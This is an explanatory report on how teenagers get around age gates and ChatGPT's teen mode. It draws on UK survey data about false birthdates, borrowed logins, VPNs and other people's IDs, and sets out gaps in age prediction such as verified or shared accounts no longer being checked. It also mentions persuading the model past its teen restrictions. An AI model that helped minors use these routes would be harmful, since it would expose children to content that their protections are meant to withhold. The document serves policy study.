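# How Teenagers Get Around Age Gates and Teen Modes in AI Products

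## What are age gates and teen modes, and what counts as getting around them?

An age gate is any point at which a product asks for or checks a user's age before granting access or unlocking a feature. Websites that sell alcohol or show pornography have used age gates for decades, often as a box to tick. AI companies now use them too, and several have added a teen mode, a restricted version of the product for users the company believes are under 18. Some minors still end up with the adult version, which counts as circumvention if they or someone helping them acted deliberately to get it.

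Most measurements of how minors respond to age gates come from social media, dating and pornography services. Chatbot makers have borrowed these services' age-gate methods, but offering a teen mode is harder than keeping minors out, which is all a pornography site has to do. The maker has to decide correctly which version each account should have and what the restricted version should decline to do in each message. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* separates the same two decisions and predicts that neither will be perfect.

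### How a service can learn a user's age

Age assurance covers all methods of establishing a user's age or age range. Each method provides evidence of something slightly different.

| Method | What the service learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration: the user states a birthdate or ticks a box | What the user chose to state | Whether it is true |
| Photo-ID matching: software compares an identity document with a picture of the user | A date of birth from an official record, and that the face fits the document | Who uses the account afterwards |
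| Open banking: the user lets a bank confirm that its customer is an adult | That the bank's customer is over 18 | Whether the customer is the person at the screen |
| Credit card check: the service tests for a valid card, which UK issuers give only to adults | That the user has the details of an adult's card | Whose card it is |
| Mobile operator check: the operator confirms that a number carries no child content filter | That the operator treats the account holder as an adult | Who is holding the phone |
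| Digital identity service: an app stores an age that its provider confirmed earlier, and passes on the result | Whatever the earlier check established | Who unlocked the app |
| Email-based age estimation: software looks at where else the owner has used an address, for instance with a bank or a utility | How likely the address is to be an adult's | Exact age, and who is typing |
| Facial age estimation: software estimates age from a picture or video of the face | An apparent age, with a margin of error | Exact age, and identity |
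| Age prediction: software guesses age from account data and behaviour | How closely the account resembles a minor's | Exact age, and who is using the account today |

Age verification, in the strict sense, means confirming a user's age from a record, such as an identity document or a bank's data. Its weakness is that the record may belong to someone else. A bank can correctly confirm that its customer is 44 while the customer's son is holding the phone. Facial age estimation checks the person at the camera, provided that the service uses liveness detection (a test that the face belongs to a live person who is present, and not to a photograph). But a face doesn't show a date of birth, and people of 17 and 19 look much alike. Photo-ID matching addresses both weaknesses but requires the user to provide a document such as a passport. Age prediction has both weaknesses, but it requires nothing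 from the user and can keep running for as long as the account exists.

Any estimate of age can produce two kinds of error. A minor classed as an adult gets the adult version, and an adult classed as a minor loses features until they prove their age. A service can trade one error for the other by setting a challenge age, a threshold above the legal age. If the legal age is 18 and the challenge age is 22, anyone the software judges to be under 22 must pass a second check, perhaps by showing a driving licence. Fewer 16-year-olds then get the adult version, but many 20-year-olds have to take the second check.

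The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography services to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at telling children (anyone under 18) from adults. The same rule applies to services for user-made content that children are likely to use, unless they prohibit pornography and harmful material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, judges a method by four criteria, which its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) restates. Roughly, the method must give right answers in testing (technical accuracy), hold up across devices, conditions and attempts to cheat (robustness), work consistently (reliability), and work about as well for one demographic group as for another (fairness).

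Self-declaration cannot meet the standard. Ofcom lists seven methods that can, shown between the first and last rows of the table, and the list is open to additions. Using a listed method does not guarantee that a service meets the standard. Ofcom found some services using listed methods without steps that its guidance calls for, such as liveness detection or a challenge age. Age prediction, which Ofcom calls age inference, is not on the list. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of the models that social media services use, and wants those services to replace or supplement them unless they can show with reliable evidence that the models work.

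Ofcom examined 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services, but no chatbots, and it looked only at the line between under and over 18. Its standard is still useful for judging chatbots, because the two methods Ofcom leaves off its list, a stated birthdate and age prediction, are the two ChatGPT relies on first.

### One account's path through ChatGPT

Users first state their birthdate, which nobody checks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, the teen mode OpenAI launched in August 2026. Teenagers who answer honestly go through little or no further sorting.

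A user who states an adult age gets the adult version, and age prediction then works in the background. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published when the rollout began, lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. The stated age is therefore only one input, and the software can overrule it. Predictions also change, so an account may be treated as an adult's for months and then move into the teen mode. The account stays active, and its owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

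OpenAI's documents are less clear about what happens when the software is unsure. In its original plan, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI promised to "default to the under-18 experience" whenever it lacked confidence or had incomplete information, and it repeated the commitment in slightly different words that December and the following January. Read literally, this could put most new adult users in the teen mode, since a new account has almost no history to judge. The help page describes a narrower rule, under which the teen mode comes on when the system predicts that an account may belong to someone under 18. None of these documents gives a figure for how sure the software has to be, so outsiders cannot tell how many uncertain accounts end up in the teen mode.

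Users can return to the adult version of ChatGPT by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. With a document, it reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photograph. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. The teen protections are removed if the result is 18 or over; otherwise, they may stay on or return. Users can keep using the restricted version without verifying, although the help page also mentions separate notices that require some accounts to verify by a deadline.

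Access to the age check has narrowed since the launch. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that wrongly classed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its current help page, availability varies by account. Adults moved into the teen mode by an updated prediction can verify at any time, but everyone else has to look in their settings to see whether they can. This leaves minors with one fewer way out of the teen mode, and it may inconvenience adults who mistyped their birthdate.

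The identity check is mostly for people who want to leave the teen mode, so an account with an adult birthdate and adult-looking habits will normally never face it. Ofcom describes the same pattern on some social media services, which ask for an age and then use a model to look for signs that the answer was false. It calls this the passive approach. Passing the identity check is close to final, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified. That is reasonable for an adult who has just shown a passport, but if a minor gets through Persona, nothing in the account's later behaviour will trigger another age prediction.

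### What the teen mode changes

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as "the same capable ChatGPT" with added protections and tools. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that it was available on free and paid personal plans from 18 August 2026, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September.

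Many of the additions concern schoolwork. When a pupil seems to want a finished assignment, the system can suggest Study Mode, which offers hints and questions instead of an answer. A parent or the teenager can also set hours when new chats open in Study Mode. The teen version adds reminders to take a break and a caution before some image uploads, and it shows no advertising. It leaves at least one adult feature largely intact. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table that compares the teen and adult versions, eligible American teenagers can connect their medical records to ChatGPT much as adults can, unless a linked parent switches the feature off.

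The restrictions that a teenager might want to avoid limit what the model will discuss. The teen mode reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's earlier rule on relationships blocked romantic roleplay. Since the August launch, ChatGPT should also avoid all romantic language with under-18s, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

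These rules come from the Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The company's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teen safety first even where it conflicts with other goals, point teenagers towards offline relationships and trusted resources, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what they can expect. It also lists subjects that call for extra care, including self-harm and suicide, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous activities and substances, disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The model should urge a teenager in imminent danger to contact emergency services.

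Some of the rules address attempts to get around them. OpenAI's *Teen safety freedom and privacy*, which accompanied the original plan, said that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting", which rules out the most obvious excuse. The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. A copy of the December 2025 text on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, gives the order from highest to lowest: fixed root rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from outside developers, and instructions from the user. Rules that vary with age can be set at system level, and the system can tell the model that the Under-18 Principles apply to a particular conversation. If a teenager types that he is really 25, that is a user-level message and has too little authority to override a system-level rule.

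OpenAI describes these principles as intended behaviour, and acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Only outside tests can show how often ChatGPT for Teens breaks its rules.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and manage some features. They may also receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute danger, but they cannot read the conversations. The link is voluntary for both parent and teenager. According to eWeek, a teenager can disconnect it, but the parent then receives a notice.

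Other companies set different age rules and change them often, so the rules described here are those of late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic required users of Claude to be 18, which gives Claude an age gate and no teen mode, and closed accounts that it confirmed belonged to minors. Google admitted teenagers to Gemini with additional content rules, and let parents open it to younger children through its Family Link controls. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, but let them keep using its general assistant, Meta AI. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended chat. The choice between a teen mode and a ban affects what a teenager gains by lying about their age. A 15-year-old can get into an adults-only product only by lying, and then receives the full adult version, whereas a product with a teen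 mode gives restricted access to a 15-year-old who tells the truth.

### Four places to avoid a protection

A minor can give a false birthdate at sign-up. This takes no skill, and it always works where self-declaration is the only gate. ChatGPT also uses age prediction as a second check.

A minor can try to get past the age check itself by presenting a face or document that isn't their own, or by having an adult take the check for them. Hiding their location also counts, since it can make a service apply the rules of a country that doesn't require a check. This matters most where laws differ between countries, and less for a teen mode that a company applies worldwide.

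A minor can skip both stages by using someone else's account. The account carries the age of the person who set it up, and if an adult does most of the typing, age prediction will be based mostly on the adult's activity. A verified adult account is even more vulnerable, because age prediction no longer runs on it.

A minor whom the age system has correctly placed in teen mode can try to talk the model out of its restrictions. Whether this works depends on how reliably the model follows its rules. Social media and pornography services have no close equivalent, so their figures are of little help on this route.

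A teenager can also switch to a chatbot that has no age gate, which researchers call displacement. This doesn't bypass any safeguard, so the first company's records may show it only as a fall in traffic, but the teenager may be worse off than before.

### Circumvention, error and safeguard failure

A hypothetical 15-year-old, Nora, wants the adult version of ChatGPT, so she signs up with a birthdate that makes her 19. This counts as circumvention whether or not it works. Age prediction may classify her as a minor and move her account to the teen mode, in which case the attempt has failed. If it classifies her as an adult instead, she has adult access both because she lied and because the software made a mistake. A survey that asks teenagers whether they have ever given a false birthdate can measure how many have lied, but not how many of them kept adult access.

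Suppose another service asks Nora to look into her camera. She does so without any disguise, and the software estimates that she is 19. The age check has made an error, but Nora hasn't gotten around it. She may not even know that a restricted version exists. Tests on cooperative volunteers measure how often the software makes this kind of error, but their results are a poor guide to how well it would work if she tried to fool it.

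In the last case, Nora gives ChatGPT her real birthdate and is placed in the teen mode. She asks directly for help losing weight before a school dance, and the model replies with a starvation diet. This is a safeguard failure, because the model's rules forbid that reply and she did nothing to get around them. If the model had refused and Nora had then reworded her request to get past the refusal, getting the same diet would have counted as circumvention. The harm to her could be the same either way, but the remedy would differ, since better age checks don't help a girl whose age the company already knows.

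Circumvention can be hard to identify because it often depends on intent. A 15-year-old who asks for a love scene may be testing the rules or doing her English homework, and the transcript can look the same either way. Intent also matters when families share devices. If Nora picks up the family tablet and types into her mother's open account, she has avoided the teen mode without meaning to, but if she borrows the password because her own account refused her, she has circumvented it. Teens in either situation will usually answer yes to a survey question about using a parent's account. If Nora's father sets up her account with his own birthdate, that counts as circumvention by a helper, even though he may think of it as giving permission.

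## How many minors use a false birthdate or an adult's account?

Roughly one in five UK children with a social media profile has one that lists them as an adult. In another survey, 13% of children said they had entered a false birthdate in the previous two months, and 9% said they had used someone else's login. Neither survey gives a rate for any AI product. The figures are still useful because chatbots often ask for a birthdate the same way social media does, and some use the same accounts.

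### Children with adult profiles

Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) reports a survey by the research company Yonder of 1,039 social media users aged 8 to 17 on six large platforms. Of those with their own profile, 32% were 18 or over according to the platform's records, a measure Ofcom calls "user age".

YouGov took over the survey in 2023. Its three waves up to August 2024 put the share at 22%, 21% and 22%, according to Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024). Ofcom warns that these figures aren't directly comparable with Yonder's 32% from 2022. Unlike Yonder's calculation, YouGov's allows for children who have changed the birthdate on their profile since signing up, so 32% may have been too high.

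The August 2024 wave sampled 1,709 social media users, and YouGov could calculate a user age for 1,476 of them. Adult profiles were more common among older children: 17% of 8- to 12-year-olds had one, compared with 26% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 28% of 16- and 17-year-olds. A 12-year-old with an adult profile is at least five years from turning 18, while a 17-year-old may be only a few months away.

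Ofcom regards these figures as minimums. YouGov reached the children through their parents, which may have made them less willing to admit they had lied. YouGov also had to estimate the age given at sign-up for the fifth of children who couldn't remember it, generally by assuming that a child who joined too young had claimed to be 13.

YouGov raised the 22% figure by counting only the oldest age each child used, since about a quarter of the children had different ages on different platforms. A girl with one adult profile and four that give her real age therefore counts as having an adult user age. On individual platforms, the share with an adult age ranged from 10% of children with a Pinterest profile to 21% of those on Facebook or X. These figures are more useful than the 22% for estimating the rate on a single chatbot.

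The last wave, in January and February 2025, had a final sample of 1,793 children and calculated user age the same way, according to Ofcom's *Children’s Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*. Ofcom's *Notification of proposed changes to the children's online user ages research* gave "minimal changes in trends" between waves as the reason for surveying once a year instead of twice, so 22% was probably still about right in early 2025.

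Ofcom then cancelled the 2026 wave. Its *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* explains that the method is "no longer feasible" now that the Protection of Children codes, the detailed rules for services under the Online Safety Act, are in force. The series therefore ends about six months before those rules took effect in July 2025, so it can't show whether they reduced the number of children with adult profiles.

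More recent evidence is less direct. Ofcom separately surveyed 8-to-17-year-olds with social media profiles. In January 2026, 43% of those who remembered an age check had met a method stronger than self-declaration, up from 25% the previous July, but more than half still didn't report meeting one. *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026) gives figures from a survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2026. A third of those aged 9 to 12 used TikTok, and about a quarter used Instagram or Snapchat, although all three have a minimum age of 13. Some of these children may have been using a parent's profile, but many under-13s are clearly still getting access.

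### Why a lie at ten makes an adult at fifteen

Most children who lie to join a social media platform need only claim to be 13. The false birthdate stays on the account, so the platform later records them as adults too early by the same number of years. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will be recorded as 18 when she is 15. Ofcom gives the example of Adam, who signs up at 8 by claiming to be 13 and can see adult content at 13.

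A child may have lied about her age once to message her friends, not to reach anything meant for adults, and forgotten about it by the time the platform started treating her as an adult. A survey of teenagers' recent behaviour would not count her.

This can't explain all of the adult profiles, though. A 12-year-old whose profile now says 18 would have had to sign up at 7 if she first claimed to be 13. Some children start that early, but many of the 8-to-12-year-olds with adult profiles probably claimed to be older than 13 when they signed up, or used a parent's birthdate.

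A birthdate that a child has changed may still be false. Around a quarter of the children in the 2024 survey said they had changed theirs since setting up a profile. Ofcom suggests that some may have switched to a different age after they started seeing unsuitable content, or because the platform queried the original date. Others may have misunderstood the question and been describing sign-up, when the platform refused their real birthdate and they tried again with one that made them older.

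Some children also keep using a platform after it asks them to prove their age. Among 8-to-12-year-olds who use Facebook, 39% said it had asked them to prove their date of birth. The survey leaves out children who stopped using Facebook because of the request, so we can't use it to estimate how often such requests work.

Children can also age out of a chatbot's teen mode early. A ten-year-old who tells ChatGPT she is 13 gets the teen mode three years early, and she could move into the adult version at 15 if nothing corrects her record. Hardly anyone can have done so yet, because ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Even a child who joined that month with a stated age of 13 has not reached 18 on OpenAI's records, and the first of these accounts will do so around the end of 2026. For now, a minor with an adult birthdate on ChatGPT almost certainly claimed to be at least 14 at sign-up, and had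 to claim to be at least 18 to get the adult version immediately.

Age prediction may catch some of these users, but only after a delay. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) points out that this software can be used only after a child has signed up and been active long enough to leave evidence. A child who lies about their age can therefore have adult access for a time, even if the lie is later detected.

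### What children say they have done

*The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, surveyed 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents between 15 September and 1 October 2025. It asked the children about actions instead of profiles, namely whether they or their friends had used any of several methods in the past two months to reach features, apps, platforms or websites that they were "limited from using due to your age". 32% said they had done so themselves.

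The report's summary gives the share for each method as a percentage of all 1,270 children, so the 13% who used a false birthdate are 13% of the whole group, not of the 32% who got around a check. The last column below divides each share by 32% to show roughly how common the method was among the children who got around a check.

| Method in the past two months | Share of all children | Approximate share of those who bypassed a check |
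|---|---|---|
| Entered a false birthdate | 13% | 41% |
| Used someone else's login | 9% | 28% |
| Used someone else's device | 8% | 25% |
| Used a VPN, which can hide the user's location | 7% | 22% |
| Used someone else's ID | 6% | 19% |
| Used a random photo to pass a facial age check | 3% | 9% |

The shares in the middle column add up to more than 32% because some children used several methods. The share of all children who borrowed a login or a device is therefore between 9%, if everyone who borrowed a device also borrowed a login, and 17%, if nobody did both.

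The 13% who had entered a false birthdate and the 22% of children with profiles who had an adult user age come from surveys that count different things, so neither figure is a good substitute for the other. A 14-year-old who lied to Instagram at 10 and hasn't lied since belongs in Ofcom's 22% but not in the 13%. A 12-year-old who claimed last week to be 13 belongs in the 13%, even though her new profile doesn't give her an adult user age. The samples also differ, since Ofcom included 17-year-olds and left out children with no profile of their own.

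The 32% also doesn't measure how often age checks fail, because Internet Matters counted simple birthdate boxes as age checks, along with face scans and identity documents. In its *Response to Internet Matters report*, the Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, argues that a false birthdate shows there was no age assurance, because nothing was checked. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right on this point, since a false birthdate doesn't show whether a face scan would have stopped the child.

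More children believed that age checks were easy to get past than had recently got past one. Overall, 46% said it was easy and 17% said it was difficult, while the rest were neutral or didn't know. Among those aged 13 and over, 52% said it was easy, compared with 41% of younger children. The difference in reported behaviour was smaller, with 35% of teenagers and 29% of younger children saying they had recently got past a check. Presumably many children know a way around the checks but don't need it, or have heard of one from friends but never tried it.

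Among children who had met an age check, 34% had chosen not to complete one. Some said it was too much effort, and others said the check made them realise the content was for older people. So an age gate may still deter mildly curious children, even if a determined 13-year-old can pass it in seconds.

### When parents help

In the same survey, 26% of parents had allowed their child to bypass an age check, including 17% who had helped and 9% who had permitted it or knowingly ignored it. One mother told a focus group that she had helped her son past a check on a game because she knew the game and was happy for him to play it. A 12-year-old girl said that her mother had supplied her own ID so that the girl could livestream on TikTok, where the girl doesn't show her face.

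These parents had mostly decided that the activity was safe for their particular child. Ofcom heard similar reasoning in its 2022 interviews with 18 families and eight focus groups. Parents didn't want their children to miss out on what their friends were doing, and some thought a child's maturity mattered more than their age. Some regarded the minimum ages for social media and games as fairly arbitrary. In the accompanying survey, up to two-thirds of the 8-to-12-year-olds with their own profiles had help from a parent or guardian in setting up at least one. These parents didn't necessarily help enter a false age, but many must have known about it, because platforms with a minimum age of 13 don't normally open accounts for younger children who give their real age.

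danah boyd and colleagues surveyed American parents for their 2011 paper *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* and found that many knew their under-13s were on Facebook and had often helped them join. US law required companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Facebook, like many other services, avoided this duty by banning under-13s. Parents who were willing to consent then had no official way to do so, and in practice they consented by helping their child give a false birthdate.

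How far this applies to an AI product depends on what the company lets parents approve. A parent who approves of Gemini can use Google's Family Link and doesn't need to lie. Anthropic limits Claude to adults and gives parents no such option. A father who thinks his 16-year-old can handle Claude has to accept the rule or break it, and if he breaks it, Anthropic's records show only an adult customer.

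The 26% of parents and the 32% of children were answering different questions, so the 6-point difference is not the share of children who act without permission. A parent who allowed one bypass may also not know about others. Among parents, 62% said they were concerned about their child bypassing age checks, falling to 40% among parents of 15- and 16-year-olds. Some of the concerned parents may also have helped their child bypass a check, and object only to bypasses they didn't allow.

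Internet Matters also found that 37% of children who didn't discuss their online activities with their parents had bypassed a check, compared with 26% of those who did. Internet Matters suggests that open communication may encourage safer behaviour, but children who bypass checks also have a reason not to tell their parents, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and no account at all

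An account opened with a false birthdate still belongs to a minor and is used the way a minor would use it. When a boy uses his mother's login, the account belongs to an adult and has her age and mostly her history on it. His homework questions might stand out, but parents ask about homework too.

A boy who uses his mother's ChatGPT account also loses the protections that depend on OpenAI knowing he exists. He has no teen account linked to hers, so OpenAI sends no alert if he writes about harming himself. But his mother may be able to read his conversations in her chat history, which the official controls wouldn't let her do. This might even be safer for a family that talks openly about what he is doing, although he would still be talking to the adult version.

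No single classification is right for an account that a family shares. Suppose age prediction correctly detects that children are using the account and moves it into teen mode. The mother loses features she is entitled to, so she verifies her age, and OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. The children then have the adult version permanently.

The Age Verification Providers Association describes borrowed logins and devices as collusion, comparable to an adult buying age-restricted goods for a minor. That comparison fits the mother who held up her ID for TikTok, but is less apt for a family tablet left unlocked, since the adult may not know a minor is using it. The association says that repeating age checks occasionally could reduce the problem, especially if the service also monitors for activity that doesn't fit the account holder's age.

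Some children don't log in at all. Ofcom's 2024 survey found that only 67% of the 8-to-17-year-olds who used YouTube had their own profile there, compared with 93% of those who used Snapchat. The others watched through someone else's profile or without one. When a chatbot works without an account, the company has no birthdate to check and little or no history from which to predict the user's age. It can put every anonymous visitor in a restricted version, which inconveniences adults, or accept that some children will get the adult version. Surveys that count only children with their own profiles don't measure how many use a service without logging in.

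### How far the figures carry over to chatbots

According to Lai, 71% of UK children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot by spring 2026, up from 64% a year earlier. This includes children who tried one only once, even on a friend's phone, and it doesn't show how many have their own account or which version they get. Multiplying 71% by 22% therefore wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of how many minors have adult chatbot accounts.

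The Internet Matters survey may include a little chatbot use without identifying it. The most common reasons for getting around a check were to use a social media platform the child was too young for (34%), to get into an online game or its community (30%) and to chat or send messages (29%). Chatbots weren't among the listed reasons, so a child who had lied about their age to use one might have chosen the messaging answer or none.

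The rate may be lower on a product such as ChatGPT. Much of the lying about age on social media comes from children under 13, whom the platform would otherwise turn away. A 14-year-old can join ChatGPT with her real birthdate and get most of what she needs for school, so she has little reason to lie unless the remaining restrictions bother her. This reasoning doesn't apply to adults-only chatbots.

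The social media figures probably apply most directly to chatbots that use an existing account. Gemini runs on Google accounts, as YouTube does, and 19% of children with a YouTube profile had an adult user age in 2024. Meta AI is built into Instagram, where the figure was also 19%. A child who gave a false birthdate when signing up for YouTube or Instagram may therefore be treated as an adult by the chatbot without lying again, unless Google or Meta has since corrected the age on the account.

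## Did UK age checks send children to VPNs or unchecked sites?

To some extent they did both. The Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025, and the number of daily VPN users in the UK has since risen by about a million. Only around one child in twenty reports using a VPN to reach something meant for older people, so most of the new users are probably adults. The evidence that some children went to pornography sites with no age check is more direct, but it comes from a few dozen children. None of these figures concerns an AI product, and a VPN is much less useful for getting around ChatGPT's teen mode than for getting around a pornography site's age gate.

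### What a VPN changes and what it leaves alone

A website usually works out a visitor's country from their IP address, a number that identifies their internet connection. A VPN (virtual private network) passes the visitor's traffic through a server somewhere else, so the website receives the server's address and treats the visitor as being in the server's country.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Online Safety Act covers every service accessible in the UK, including foreign ones. But a foreign pornography site can limit its checks to visitors who appear to be in the UK, and it has good reason to, because checks cost money and drive visitors away. A 15-year-old in Leeds who uses a VPN to appear to be abroad may never see the check. If the site doesn't require an account, it has little other information about where the visitor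 is.

A VPN doesn't change what a company has stored on an account. Suppose Nora, the 15-year-old from earlier, gave ChatGPT her real birthdate and now connects through a server in Canada. OpenAI still has her birthdate, so a teen mode that applies worldwide would still cover her. If she had claimed to be 19, the VPN wouldn't hide the habits that might reveal her age, since location isn't among the signals OpenAI lists for age prediction.

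Location can still make a small difference. Persona asks for different evidence in different countries, so a VPN might change which check a user faces. Location would matter more if a company restricted its chatbot for teenagers in only one country. Whether a VPN worked would then depend on whether the company used the user's current apparent location or the country recorded on the account.

### Who the extra VPN users are

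Ofcom estimates that 2.2 million people a day now use VPN apps in the UK, compared with 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. The estimate comes from Similarweb, a company that models web and app traffic, and covers phone apps only. It doesn't show how old the users are or what they use the VPN for.

*Children's Circumvention Behaviours Online*, from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), cites an older Ofcom estimate that daily VPN users temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million. Ofcom has since changed its data supplier, and the new data show that use stayed high after the first spike. It now looks as though many people kept using their VPNs beyond the first few weeks.

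Children getting around age checks probably account for only a minority of the increase. Great Britain has roughly 5.5 million people aged 11 to 17, so the 5% who told Ofcom they had used a VPN to get around the checks would be about 275,000. Even if all of them did so every day, they would be little more than a quarter of the extra million. About 18% of the age group would have to do so daily to account for the whole rise.

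Adults have their own reasons to avoid age checks. According to Ofcom, 96% of regular users of online pornography who had ways of bypassing age checks had concerns about their personal data. The VPN figures include adults who don't want to show their passport to a pornography site, as well as children.

### What children say about VPNs

Ofcom surveyed 2,167 British children aged 11 to 17 in March 2026. A quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, and 5% had used one in that period to reach content meant for older people or age-restricted features. *Experiences of Age Assurance, Use of VPNs* (2026), Ofcom's page of survey data, now lists a second wave, so the March figures are no longer the most recent.

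DSIT's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* reports similar results from 2,299 children of the same ages in May 2026. In both surveys, use rose with age, from about one in six 11- and 12-year-olds to 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

Other organisations have surveyed children on similar questions. The VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group, commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,558 children. Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children in October and November 2025, separately from its survey of how children get around age checks. Childnet, a British online-safety charity, surveyed children and parents for *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025).

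| Survey | Ages | Used a VPN | Used one to reach age-restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, March 2026 | 11–17 | 25% in six months | 5%, content or features |
| DSIT, May 2026 | 11–17 | 22% in three months, 26% ever | 7%, websites, apps or games |
| VPN Trust Initiative, 2026 | 11–17 | 14% in twelve months | About 1%, content only |
| Internet Matters, autumn 2025 | 9–17 | 8% in twelve months | About 1%, adult content |
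| Childnet, 2025 | 8–17 | 21% ever | No comparable figure |

The figures for overall VPN use conflict. The VPN Trust Initiative found that 14% of children had used a VPN over twelve months, while Ofcom found 25% for the same ages over six months, even though the longer period should give the higher figure. Question design may explain part of the gap. Ofcom listed online activities and asked children how they had done each one, with a VPN among the possible answers, which may have reminded them of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

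Internet Matters' two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the survey described in the previous section, 7% of children had used a VPN to get past an age limit in a two-month period, while in this one only 8% had used a VPN for any purpose in a year.

The figures in the last column are more consistent than they look, because the surveys define the purpose differently. The VPN Trust Initiative counts only content meant for older people, whereas Ofcom and DSIT also count features or games. The industry survey also found that 5% had used a VPN for some kind of circumvention, but this includes getting past parental controls and school filters. DSIT's 7% may be slightly high. It comes from the 22% of VPN users who said they wanted age-restricted material, and 22% of the 26% who had ever used a VPN is a little under 6%.

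Children most often say they use VPNs for privacy. In DSIT's survey, 30% of VPN users said they wanted to keep their activity private, 27% wanted to reach certain websites, apps or games, and 25% wanted to watch videos from other countries. The VPN Trust Initiative, whose members would lose business if the government restricted VPNs, cites such answers as evidence against the idea that children use VPNs to avoid age checks. But a child who wants privacy may want it from a parent, and any reluctance to admit breaking a rule would make avoiding age checks look less common than it is. Ofcom warns that its own 5% figure may be too low for the same reason.

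### Whether children's use rose in July 2025

Survey results conflict on whether children contributed to the July increase in VPN use. Cawthorne (2025), presenting Childnet's results for the UK Safer Internet Centre in *Research highlight series*, concluded that the spike "cannot be attributed to children". She noted that 23% of young users said they had started in the last three months, about the same as the 21% who had started a year ago.

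This comparison doesn't rule out a rise, because "1 year ago" probably covers a longer period than "In the last 3 months". The neighbouring options are six months and two years, so a child who chose "1 year ago" could have started at any time over a period much longer than three months. If so, similar percentages would mean that children had recently been starting at a faster rate.

Childnet's full report describes a significant increase in children starting to use VPNs within the past year. Of the children who knew when they had started, 70% said it was within that year. But much of that year came before the age checks began in July, so the checks can't be the only cause. Childnet also warns that some of its results by age are based on small samples.

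Other evidence points to a small effect at most. Internet Matters found no statistically significant change in children's VPN use over two years. When Ofcom asked parents in October 2025 about the previous three months, 4% said their child had started using a VPN and 3% said their child was using one more often. Parents may not know whether their children use VPNs, though. UK Safer Internet Centre's *New research from Childnet into VPNs* quotes a young person who noticed websites becoming stricter after the Act and said, "I know a lot of people using it".

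### Why another survey found 77%

In February 2026, Ofcom found that 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds in a different survey had used a VPN. The figure in its general survey of children was 31%, but the two surveys covered different groups.

The 77% comes from a survey of 5,591 people aged 16 and over who said they had accessed pornography online, so it leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds who hadn't or wouldn't admit it. Ofcom also set quotas to match the age and sex of people who use adult sites, which made the sample 75% male. Internet Matters found that boys were twice as likely as girls to have used a VPN, so the male majority alone would raise the figure.

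The 77% figure also counts anyone who had ever used a VPN, for any reason, whereas the general survey asked about the previous six months. It would include an older girl who used one once, at 13, to watch a foreign television programme.

The sample probably explains most of the gap. DSIT also asked whether children had ever used a VPN, and only 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds in its general sample said yes. The 77% is therefore a poor estimate for teenagers as a whole, but it suggests that VPN experience is common among the older teenagers most likely to encounter an adult site's age check. An average for all 11- to 17-year-olds would partly hide this group's behaviour.

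### The government's decision not to age-gate VPNs

Some officials wanted VPN providers to check users' ages. The Independent reported that the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called VPNs "absolutely a loophole that needs closing". Ministers were considering such checks in February 2026, and TechRadar's *UK government may 'age restrict or limit children’s VPN use'* reported that the government said it might restrict children's use if VPNs undermined online safety protections.

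In July 2026, the UK government decided that it would "not ban or age-gate VPNs", according to DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's response to a public consultation. It has instead asked Ofcom to research how services can detect and limit circumvention, including through VPNs. It will also publish guidance for parents and urge VPN companies to make their products less accessible to children without a parent's consent.

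DSIT gives several reasons, including that adults would have to prove their age to use a privacy tool and that children might switch to riskier VPNs that ignored the rule. Young people on the boards that advise the UK Safer Internet Centre had warned that VPNs from untrustworthy sources could carry harmful software. DSIT also relied on the survey evidence that false birthdates and borrowed accounts are more common than VPNs as ways around a check.

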